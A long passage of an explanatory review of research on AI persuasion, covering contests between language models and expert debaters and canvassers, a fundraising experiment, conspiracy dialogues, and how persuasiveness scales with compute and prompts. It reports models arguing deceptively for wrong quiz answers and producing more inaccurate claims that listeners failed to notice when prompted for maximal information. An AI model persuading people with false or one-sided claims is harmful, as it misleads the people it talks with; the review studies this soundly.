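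The real correlation probably varies a lot between tasks. The sales experiment suggests that it is strong for short product descriptions. Wen and colleagues used passing the two simplest tests as a proxy for human programmers' judgements. This proxy correlated with the judgements at 0.59, nearly as closely as two people's judgements did with each other (0.63). Proxies are less promising for political and moral opinions. In the pro-environmental study, simulated copies of the participants reacted several times as strongly as the participants did.

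A model's success at persuading simulated listeners it wasn't trained on is only weak evidence that it can persuade people. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models learned from much of the same text, so they may share the same weaknesses. A persuader that exploits those weaknesses could succeed with all of these models and still fail with people.

Liu et al. and Cheng and You both penalised the persuader for moving too far from the original model. The penalty makes it harder for the persuader to exploit the listener's mistakes but also limits how much the persuader can learn.

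Researchers have begun to check simulated listeners against real people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* uses 84 human cases as a reference for simulated ones. A more direct check would randomly assign people to a trained or an untrained persuader and measure their opinions afterwards. If final attitudes have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the UK study, about 900 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain. That would take roughly 1,800 conversations, an eighth of the number Liu and colleagues simulated to train their model.

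## How do current systems compare with skilled people, and what gives them their edge?

The models that researchers have tested against skilled human persuaders were commercial models working from a prompt, with no special training for persuasion. In 2025 the combined evidence suggested that such models were about as persuasive as people. Since then, these models have beaten tournament winners, competitive debaters and professional fundraisers in typed conversation, apparently because they can supply far more information in the same time.

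### From parity to a lead over paid amateurs

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 comparisons between models and people from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. Assuming that opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the models led by half a point, and anything from a lead of about 1 point for people to about 2 points for models would fit the data.

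This average covers very different comparisons. Five of them used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the formats ranged from short propaganda texts to live political conversations with Claude. About three-quarters of the variation in the results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. The running average rose from slightly below zero to slightly above it as newer studies were added. Those studies also used more live conversation, so better models may not be the only reason for the rise.

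One of the 12 comparisons came from an early version of Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, which other papers cite as Schoenegger and colleagues. The researchers recruited 1,242 people through Prolific. Some took a quiz of ten two-choice questions involving trivia, illusions and forecasts. Others tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was wrong about half the time. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. In some chats, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the persuader. The table shows how often quiz takers answered correctly.

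| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (quiz taken alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Overall, quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When Claude argued for wrong answers, it lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, about twice as much as the human persuaders did.

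Claude and the human persuaders were both more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. Participants answering alone got 29.8% of answers wrong, and Claude's truthful arguments in effect corrected 41% of those. Its deceptive arguments overturned 22% of the answers that would have been right. For the human persuaders, the figures were 26% and 11%.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and falling by about one point per question. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. Quiz takers therefore probably learned to distrust Claude. If those who resisted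 a bad argument were simply harder to persuade, they should have followed human persuaders' later advice less often too.

In a second experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall lead over people (62.6% against 59.3%), although it was better at arguing for wrong answers. The human figures came from the first experiment, so this comparison is less reliable.

The human persuaders had an incentive to persuade, but they were not strong opponents. They wrote about 14 words per question on average, while Claude wrote 70.

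### Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers

Kobi Hackenburg's team tested models against stronger human opponents in the four experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though not every experiment used all of them.

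In the first three experiments, persuaders argued for one of ten positions on British policy. Conversations lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was a person or a machine. They measured attitudes in the same way as the study of 707 political positions and gave every model the information prompt, which had worked best in that study.

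The experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and win bonuses of £1,000. The table gives the AI's lead over each group in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Ordinary Prolific participants | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World-championship competitors, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
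| Professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers; a week to prepare | 5.9 |

The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners. They moved opinion by 6.9 points relative to the control group. The AI's effect was 5.9 points larger, almost twice that of the canvassers.

The AI's lead over the debaters depends on the analysis. It is 4.6 points in a statistical model that pools the experiments and 6.0 in the first experiment alone. For the second experiment, the researchers gave debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. These coached debaters trailed the AI by 4.1 points. Coaching may have helped, but the researchers did not compare coached and uncoached debaters within the same experiment.

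No individual human persuader did better than the AI. Skill varied little within each group, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The best of the 56 debaters would therefore be expected to score about 2.3 standard deviations, or 1.6 points, above the average debater, which is still at least three points below the AI. Having to type may have held everyone to a similar level, in which case the experiment shows less about how persuasive these people are when they can speak.

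Most of the AI's lead had disappeared when 2,782 of the listeners rated the same positions again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead (margin of error 0.5 to 2.4).

These experiments also paired strangers in text chats. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* acknowledges that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and so might friends and doctors the listener already trusts. Human persuaders could also do better when speaking aloud, although the paper cites research that found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages.

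### Raising money for Save the Children

AI systems that are better than skilled people at changing opinions may not be better at changing behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites earlier work by Hackenburg and others, which found that a model's effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. The paper's fourth experiment therefore measured donations.

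The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a British canvassing firm that raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers, again paid £140 an hour with the chance to win prizes, competed against Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, a strategy that had worked in the earlier study of political action. Conversations lasted a median of ten minutes. Each listener then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity.

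| Group | Number of listeners | Extra donation compared with the control group | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Professional canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

The 341 people in the control group talked about something else. Claude raised 14.7p more per person than the canvassers did (margin of error 11.3p to 18.1p). It increased the share of people who donated by 6.0 percentage points more than the canvassers did, and those who donated gave 12.9p more on average.

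The paper's claim that AI was more than three times as effective comes from dividing AI's effect of 21.3p by the canvassers' 6.6p. This ratio is much less certain than the difference in pence, because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

Listeners rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about. Claude's lead was largest in helping listeners plan how to act and in moving them from small commitments to larger ones. Listeners also found Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. The researchers point out that these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

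The stakes were far lower than in ordinary fundraising. AppcoUK's donors to Save the Children had given an average of about £36 of their own money, whereas participants in the experiment were dividing £1 they had just received. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the amount donated.

### What happened when the AI had to slow down

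The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to reply. The AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned some listeners to an AI that had to write and reply at roughly the debaters' pace.

Delaying the replies was simple, but the models did not reliably follow instructions about length. The researchers therefore reset the requested length each day with the formula

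next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p),

where E is the debaters' average, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already complete. Suppose the debaters' average is 51 words and, after 40% of the conversations, the model has averaged 60. The next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If the model then averages 45 words for the remaining 60%, its overall average will be 51.

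The slowed AI averaged 55 words per message and 92 seconds per reply. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI. The estimated difference between the slowed AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error from −1.7 to 1.6.

Because listeners were assigned at random, the restriction must have caused the loss of 4.2 points. At the same pace and length, the models showed no sign of being better at argument than well-prepared people. The researchers changed length and speed together, so their separate effects are unknown. A listener who waits a minute and a half for each message may lose interest, and a 55-word message has less room for explanation. Testing short, instant replies and long, slow ones would show how much each matters.

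Listeners' ratings suggest that the AI's edge comes from the information it gives. When the AI was restricted, their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell only slightly more than half as much, and they rated the AI 7.5 points more human.

The chat software probably slowed the human persuaders, who could not paste in text or type while waiting for the listener to reply. The researchers needed these rules to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a real campaign worker could prepare good paragraphs in advance and send them in seconds. Part of the AI's lead may therefore come from these restrictions.

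### How much of the edge comes from the number of claims?

The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. If both kinds of conversation lasted six turns, the slowed AI made more claims per word. It was still less persuasive, which suggests that the total amount of information matters more than its density.

The study of 707 political positions had already linked information density to persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared their eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (margin of error 0.23 to 0.38). They assigned the prompts at random, but a prompt that asks for evidence may also change the tone, structure and choice of argument. The 0.30 points therefore apply to prompts that produce more claims, and adding one more fact to a given conversation might have a different effect.

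Hackenburg and colleagues also estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between all their conditions, and 75% among commercial models. They first used a machine-learning model to predict the number of claims in each conversation from its conditions, such as the AI model, prompt and training method. They then measured how much this predicted number improved forecasts of people's final attitudes. The percentages are this improvement as a share of the most that the same conditions could explain when a second machine-learning model predicted attitude change directly.

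The 44% applies to differences between conditions and leaves out most of the variation between individual people. It also does not mean that facts cause 44% of persuasion, because more capable models may both make more claims and choose better arguments.

The number of claims and persuasion are even more closely related in the comparison with skilled people. Across 13 human and AI conditions in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, people trailed the AI by only 0.9 points, a gap indistinguishable from zero. Human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive. These are correlations, but they fit the result of the randomised restriction.

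The restriction also gives a rough check on the estimate of 0.30 points per claim. The slowed AI made about 25 fewer claims, so it should have lost about 7.5 points. It lost 4.2, or about 0.17 points per missing claim. Extra claims may therefore matter less once a conversation contains many, although the two studies used different models and issues.

The researchers suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade. Each claim could add a little to the case. A longer list could also be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. With an invented 5% chance of each claim being that argument, a list of 12 claims would have a 46% chance of including it, and a list of 37 would have an 85% chance. Or listeners might take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without evaluating each one. The data do not show which explanation is right.

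Liu, Salvi and colleagues proposed a different source for the AI's advantage, its confident wording. They attributed about 1.5 points of Claude's lead in the quiz to its greater use of words of complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". In the later contests with experts, however, the AI used fewer of these words than people did, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. Confident wording might still matter in a short quiz, where there is little room for evidence.

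### Taking the facts out of conspiracy dialogues

The restricted AI gave less information, but it still gave some. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested what happens without facts and arguments. In the same researchers' 2024 conspiracy experiment, mentioned earlier, belief had fallen by an unusually large 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. In two new experiments with 2,193 American adults, they repeated those conversations and changed one feature at a time.

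Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. A model turned the description into a single statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with the AI. The AI was GPT-4 in the first experiment and GPT-5.2 in the second, which also included a control group that talked about something unrelated.

| Change to the standard conversation | Did it substantially weaken the effect? |
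|---|---|
| The AI's instructions were to inform, not persuade | No |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | No |
| The researchers presented the exchange as a debate | No |
| The AI's replies were about half as long | No |
| Participants read one tailored message instead of having a conversation | No |
| The AI had to persuade without evidence or arguments | Yes |

In the condition without facts, the AI still told participants that the theory was false. If people had been deferring to a machine that seemed neutral and knowledgeable, this should have worked nearly as well as presenting facts. Surprise and a friendly manner also seem not to have been essential, since the effect persisted when participants expected persuasion or a debate.

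The result for shorter replies seems to conflict with the contests between AI and debaters, where cutting the length removed the AI's lead. But Costello and colleagues only halved the replies, while the debater experiment cut them by about four-fifths and added a long delay. The subject may also matter, since one good explanation of a suspicious photograph could undermine a conspiracy theory, while support for a housing policy may depend on many smaller considerations.

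Sample size is another possible reason. Most of the altered versions in the first experiment had between 127 and 164 participants. The researchers had planned the sample size to detect a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a drop of a quarter. The AI was also either allowed to use facts and arguments or not, so the experiment is better evidence that they are necessary than that using more of them works better.

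Costello and colleagues suggest that people might reduce conspiracy beliefs as well as the AI does if they could supply comparable evidence. To do that, they would have to know something about every theory a stranger might mention. The debaters and canvassers knew their ten issues in advance and could prepare, so the AI's lead might be larger when the listener chooses the subject.

### The cost in accuracy

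Hackenburg and colleagues checked the 466,769 claims that models made in the study of 707 positions. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and scores above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of messages, its scores correlated at 0.84 with professional fact-checkers' scores. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share fell when the researchers told the most persuasive models to use plenty of information.

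| Model | Accurate claims with other prompts | Accurate claims with the information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 82% | 72% |

Listeners still heard more accurate claims with the information prompt. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with that prompt and fewer than 10 with others. If we use 25 and 10 as estimates, the prompt would have doubled the number of accurate claims, from about 8 to 16, and more than quadrupled the number of inaccurate ones, from about 2 to 9 or 10.

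Selecting replies with the reward model made the Llama models more persuasive but lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The share was 12.53 points lower for the newer, more persuasive version of GPT-4o than for the older one. Supervised fine-tuning, which had barely affected persuasion, raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points.

The researchers also used machine learning to select the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points and contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, conversations averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate.

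False claims could make these conversations persuasive, since an invented statistic can fit an argument better than a real one. They could also be a by-product, because a model that has to produce 25 facts may run out of ones it knows well and start offering doubtful ones, which add to the total whether or not they are true.

The evidence favours the by-product explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, and it was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, or about half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims. Such a small change could hardly have had a large effect, so the experiment is weak evidence about how persuasive a model that fabricated much more could be.

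Across the conditions in that study, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. In the contests with experts, accurate and inaccurate claims correlated about equally strongly with persuasion. The number of accurate claims alone explained 75% of the differences between conditions, compared with 89% for all claims. If false claims had no persuasive value, leaving them out should have improved the prediction.

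Listeners did not seem to notice the false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so a high persuasive effect does not require low accuracy.

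### Does persuasion by facts speak well of human reason?

Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, sees the results as good news. In *Language models are persuasive* (2025), he argues that the models persuade as people do, with evidence and arguments, and have no magic words for changing minds. Facts worked better than the psychological techniques that researchers tried. In a later comment, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), he adds that because persuasion needs evidence, people can be persuaded only of what a persuader can reasonably claim about reality.

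The experiments partly support this. In the conspiracy dialogues, persuasion depended on facts and arguments, even among people many psychologists had considered almost immune to them. In the quiz, both Claude and the human persuaders did better when they argued for the correct answer.

But the quiz takers already knew many of the answers, which gave them some protection against bad arguments. Listeners in the political experiments had less knowledge to draw on, and they responded about equally to accurate and inaccurate claims. They were responding to what looked like evidence, which is more reasonable than responding to flattery but does not keep their conclusions accurate unless someone else checks the claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites another paper led by Thomas Costello, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*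 (2026). That paper's finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the need for evidence keeps persuasion close to the truth.

Accurate facts can also mislead, as in the earlier example of the prosecutor and the judge. Someone who hears 37 claims for a policy and none against it may not know how many good objections the model left out.

Stafford considers the danger that political groups will compete to find, distort or invent facts for their models to use. He expects people to lose trust in models that prove unreliable, which would make those models less persuasive. The quiz provides some evidence for this, because people followed Claude less often after rejecting one of its wrong answers. But people can only learn this way if they recognise that a claim is wrong, and in the political conversations they mostly did not. An inaccurate model could therefore keep their trust until a journalist,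 an opponent or another model exposed its errors.

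## How does persuasiveness grow as models improve, and is there a ceiling?

The 2025 meta-analysis found models and people about equally persuasive, and within a year newer models were beating champion debaters. If model size explains the improvement, persuasiveness should keep rising at a rate researchers can estimate, for as long as developers can afford bigger models. Experiments comparing many models suggest that size helps, but that training and prompts have recently mattered more.

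### Short messages from small and large models

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults in April and May 2024. The researchers measured size by the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. The 22 open models ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the best commercial models of the time, were probably larger, and the researchers assumed 300 billion for each. Every model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten policy issues. The open models all received the same extra training in following instructions, so differences between them should mostly reflect size.

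A model of average size moved readers by 5.77 points compared with people who read nothing. The effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of size, or 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The researchers describe this as diminishing returns, because going from 10 to 100 billion parameters would add no more than going from 1 to 10 billion, although it takes ten times as many extra parameters.

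The main analysis uses a logarithmic curve, which flattens but never stops rising, so it doesn't imply a ceiling. The researchers also tried other curves, and the best fit was one that levels off. On that curve, a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion, compared with 5.8 points on the logarithmic curve and up to 5 on a power law. But the other two curves were almost as accurate. When the researchers used each curve to predict the persuasiveness of a model they had left out, the average errors were 1.40 for the levelling curve, 1.47 for the logarithmic one and 1.51 for the power law. Bocconi University's account of the study reports a possible ceiling for single messages, based on the levelling curve.

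Much of the benefit of size seems to have come from basic competence. The researchers gave each message one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less were not persuasive, while both commercial models scored the full 3. After the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. Once a model can reliably write a clear short essay for the assigned side, making it larger may not make such essays much more persuasive. But this is a correlation, and the score may be a proxy for other improvements that the researchers didn't measure.

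The choice of message mattered more than the choice of model. After accounting for issue and model, the standard deviation in persuasive effect was 3.4 points across messages, compared with 1.0 across models of the same size. Using the earlier formula for best-of-n selection, picking from 12 messages with a scorer of accuracy 0.4 would add 1.63 × 0.4 × 3.4 = 2.2 points, about as much as making the model six times larger. A good model would gain less, because some of the variation between messages comes from weak models whose messages sometimes went off topic.

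### Larger models in conversation

In the UK study of 707 political positions, Hackenburg and colleagues measured scale by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model on its main body of text. For open models, this is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of words and word fragments in the text. For commercial models, they used outside estimates. The table shows how much more persuasive models became with each tenfold increase in compute.

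| Models | Gain in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical conversation training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The last result leaves open the possibility that scale still helps commercial models, because its margin of error includes the slope for all models. But it does show that developers' training differs enough to hide much of whatever scale contributes. The next table gives the scores we would expect from scale alone for the models in the third study, starting from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and adding 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

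| Model | Estimated compute compared with GPT-4o | Effect predicted from compute | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1 | 8.6 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 1 | 8.6 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 times | 9.8 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 | 12 times | 10.3 | 9.05 |

The newer GPT-4o was the most persuasive of the four models, and Grok-3, which probably used the most compute, came third. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is 3.14 points in this table but 3.50 in the paper. The paper's figure appears to be an average over conversations with and without reward-model selection, since the gap with selection was 3.85.

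If persuasiveness rises by 1.59 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to gain 3.50 points. OpenAI achieved the same gain in under eight months, presumably without a larger model. The researchers could not observe what OpenAI had changed in its training, and there is no sign that it was trying to make the model more persuasive.

Scale alone would be a very slow way to double the effect of the newer GPT-4o. An extra 11.76 points would take

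11.76 / 1.59 = 7.4

tenfold increases, or about 25 million times as much compute. The margin of error on the slope puts the answer anywhere between 5.5 and 11 tenfold increases. Even if the compute behind the largest models grew fivefold every year, 7.4 tenfold increases would take more than ten years.

### What the trend line leaves out

This calculation estimates only what would happen if developers increased compute and changed nothing else. The steepest and most reliable slope comes from open models that were briefly trained on general conversation and not trained to persuade. The measure of compute covers only training on the main body of text, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, the time a model spends reasoning before it replies, and tools such as web search. The two versions of GPT-4o have the same value on this measure, so a trend based on it can't explain the difference between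 them.

The forecast could also be too low if future models gain new abilities. A line fitted to current models can't be used to estimate how much persuasiveness a model would gain from, for example, planning a conversation five turns ahead and remembering which of its arguments had worked. The forecast could equally be too high, because some of the measured gain may come from small models learning to write coherently, which can happen only once.

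General ability is also an unreliable guide to persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models, including Grok 4, in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. Grok 4's developer, xAI, had reported that it scored 50.7% on a difficult test of expert knowledge, about twice the score of an OpenAI model released three months earlier. Yet Grok 4 was close to the least persuasive model in the first experiment and the least persuasive in the second.

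### The strongest combination tested

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of the best combinations of model, prompt, training and personalisation from the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive. These conversations had a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, 69% larger than that of the average condition, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

The 15.9 is close to what we would expect from the separate results. The newer GPT-4o with reply selection averaged 12.74 points across all eight prompts, and the information prompt did about 2 points better than the average prompt, possibly more with this model. The researchers also made each prediction without using the conversation it was for, which guards against picking conversations that happened to go well. But this is only the best of the combinations they tried, none of which used reinforcement learning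 for persuasion.

Newer models reached a similar level with less optimisation. In the first two experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points with the information prompt and no reply selection. In the earlier study, the same prompt moved opinion by an average of 10.60 points across mostly older and smaller models.

The gap of 3.3 points may reflect differences between the studies as well as better models. The newer experiments covered ten issues, which debaters had chosen because they expected to argue them well, while the earlier study covered hundreds. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes in the newer experiments, compared with an average of nine in the earlier study. Everyone in the newer control group had a non-political chat, compared with most people in the earlier one. Measuring how much of the gap comes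 from the models would require testing them with the same issues, prompt and control group.

### Comparing one generation with the next

Chen and colleagues kept more of these conditions constant. They ran their first experiment in August 2025 and their second in November. The second covered the same two issues but used newer models from three of the four companies. They report the increase in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, which is not comparable with points on an opinion scale. The table shows this increase in percentage points for the federal minimum wage.

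| Company | August model | Effect | November model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1 | Gemini 3 | 13.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 11.7 | GPT-5 | 14.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 12.7 | Grok 4 | 10.7 |

Grok 4 was in both experiments, and its effect fell by 2 points after the design changed. In August the chatbots argued against a higher minimum wage with everyone, while in November they argued against whatever the participant believed. Relative to Grok 4, the other three companies' models all improved. Claude's lead grew from 3.2 points to 6.0, Gemini's grew from 1.4 to 2.9, and OpenAI's model went from 1.0 behind to 3.8 ahead. Each of these changes has a margin of error of up to about 5 points, so they suggest progress but don't establish it. Chen and colleagues conclude more firmly that gains in general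 ability have made models substantially more persuasive. They also cite the fact that the 2025 models outperformed a campaign advertisement, while an older model, Claude 3.5, did not in an earlier experiment.

The prompt made a bigger difference than the generation. The researchers tested each model with a plain instruction to persuade and with the information prompt from the UK study. The results for November, averaged over both issues, were:

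| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranked first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with GPT-4.1 in August. So the information prompt is not the best choice for every model, although the UK study might suggest it is, and a trend across models can rise or fall depending on which prompt researchers use. The contests with debaters and canvassers over political opinions used the information prompt for every model, including GPT-5.4, so they may have understated how persuasive some of the models could be.

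### Limits that apply to any persuader

An opinion scale ends at 100, so people who already agree have the least room to move further. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among participants whose initial support was at the lower quartile and 3.7 points among those at the upper quartile.

Current results are still well short of this limit. If the people who disagreed in the UK study started at an average of 25, a gain of 26.5 would bring them to about 52, which is barely past neutral and 48 points below the maximum. In the contests with experts, 48% of the listeners who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, so about half remained unconvinced. The groups of human persuaders won over 24% to 34%.

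Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility of hard psychological limits. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives one account of such limits in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), where he argues that people are harder to fool than most of us assume. In his view, they compare what they hear with what they already believe, weigh the reasons they are given, and keep track of who has proved competent and well-meaning. When these checks give them no reason to change their view, they tend to keep it. His account fits the evidence that personas and flattery added little and that the conspiracy dialogues lost most of their effect without facts and arguments.

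Mercier's account doesn't include an estimate of the limit in points, however, and it leaves room for a better persuader. He argues that good reasons can lead people to accept conclusions they would otherwise reject, so a system that finds better reasons should persuade more people. How well the checks work also depends on what listeners know. In the political conversations, people mostly failed to notice false claims, so vigilance may offer little protection against invented evidence on an unfamiliar subject. It works better when the listener knows the subject well and the argument is weak.

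The effect of a single conversation also fades, which limits what it can achieve. In the UK study, 36% of the effect of one set of GPT-4o conversations remained after a month. In the contests with experts, 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If effects faded at a constant rate, an effect that fell to 36% after one month would fall to 13% after two and almost nothing after ten. The studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the change disappears quickly while a small part lasts. If the lasting share stayed at 14%, a persuader with twice the immediate effect would produce a lasting shift of 3.8 points instead of 1.9.

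Human persuaders lost at least as large a share of their effect as the AI did, so fading is not specific to AI. How much an effect fades may depend on the subject, since the reduction in conspiracy beliefs persisted for two months. People keep hearing news and opposing arguments about a housing policy, but probably hear little more about an old conspiracy theory. Repeated conversations might also slow the fading.

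### How much more text can people read?

The AI beat the debaters largely by sending more information, and reading speed limits how far that advantage can grow. Its replies averaged 294 words, so at 6.5 turns per conversation the listener had about 1,900 words to read. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading research found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, reading the replies in full takes about eight minutes of a 14-minute conversation. Most of the remaining time presumably went on thinking and typing.

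Twice as much text would take 16 minutes to read, longer than the whole conversation lasted. Readers would have to stay longer or skim, and some were probably skimming already. A faster model would make no difference, because the AI already replied in under a second.

A model could instead fit more claims into the same text. The unrestricted AI made about one checkable claim every 52 words, while the slowed version, with its short replies, made one every 29. At the slowed version's rate, 1,900 words would hold about 65 claims instead of 37. Across the conditions in these experiments, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. The 4.2-point gap between the slowed and unrestricted AI works out to about 2.6 points per doubling of the number of claims, so going from 37 to 65 would add about 2 points. This assumes that the pattern continues and that listeners can absorb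 a claim every seven seconds. Larger gains in written conversation would have to come from better content, such as choosing the claims that matter most to the listener or ordering them better.

### Limits that better methods might remove

Some apparent ceilings on persuasion applied only to the method tested. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 12 points for single messages, but noted that models trained to persuade might exceed it. Conversations in the later UK studies did exceed it, although on different issues and with British participants. Human debaters also seemed to be near a limit, since coaching led them to make 54% more claims but raised their effect by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The unrestricted AI was still more persuasive than the coached debaters, so listeners could be persuaded further than people typing at human speed had managed.

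People often cite election campaigns as evidence that persuasion has a low ceiling. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Voters in these elections usually know the candidates' parties and hear from both sides. They also pay little attention to any one leaflet or phone call, and even a good argument won't persuade people who ignore it.

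Experiments by Chen and colleagues, including Kalla, suggest that this result reflects those conditions more than a limit on how far people can be persuaded. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. Immediately afterwards, their support was 13.5 percentage points higher than the control group's, compared with an average difference of 20.3 points for the four chatbots. Even a short video can therefore have a large immediate effect on people who watch it, at least on a policy that many of them have probably thought little about. The failure of campaigns to change votes is not evidence that AI conversations have reached a limit, though AI would face many of the same obstacles outside a paid experiment.

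The minimum wage comparison is less reliable because a technical fault left the August experiment without a working video. The researchers instead used an estimate of 9.7 points from their earlier study, which they lowered to 5.9 to account for differences between the two groups of participants. A two-fifths reduction is surprising, since they describe those differences as small. The chatbots averaged 13.6 points, which is higher than either figure.

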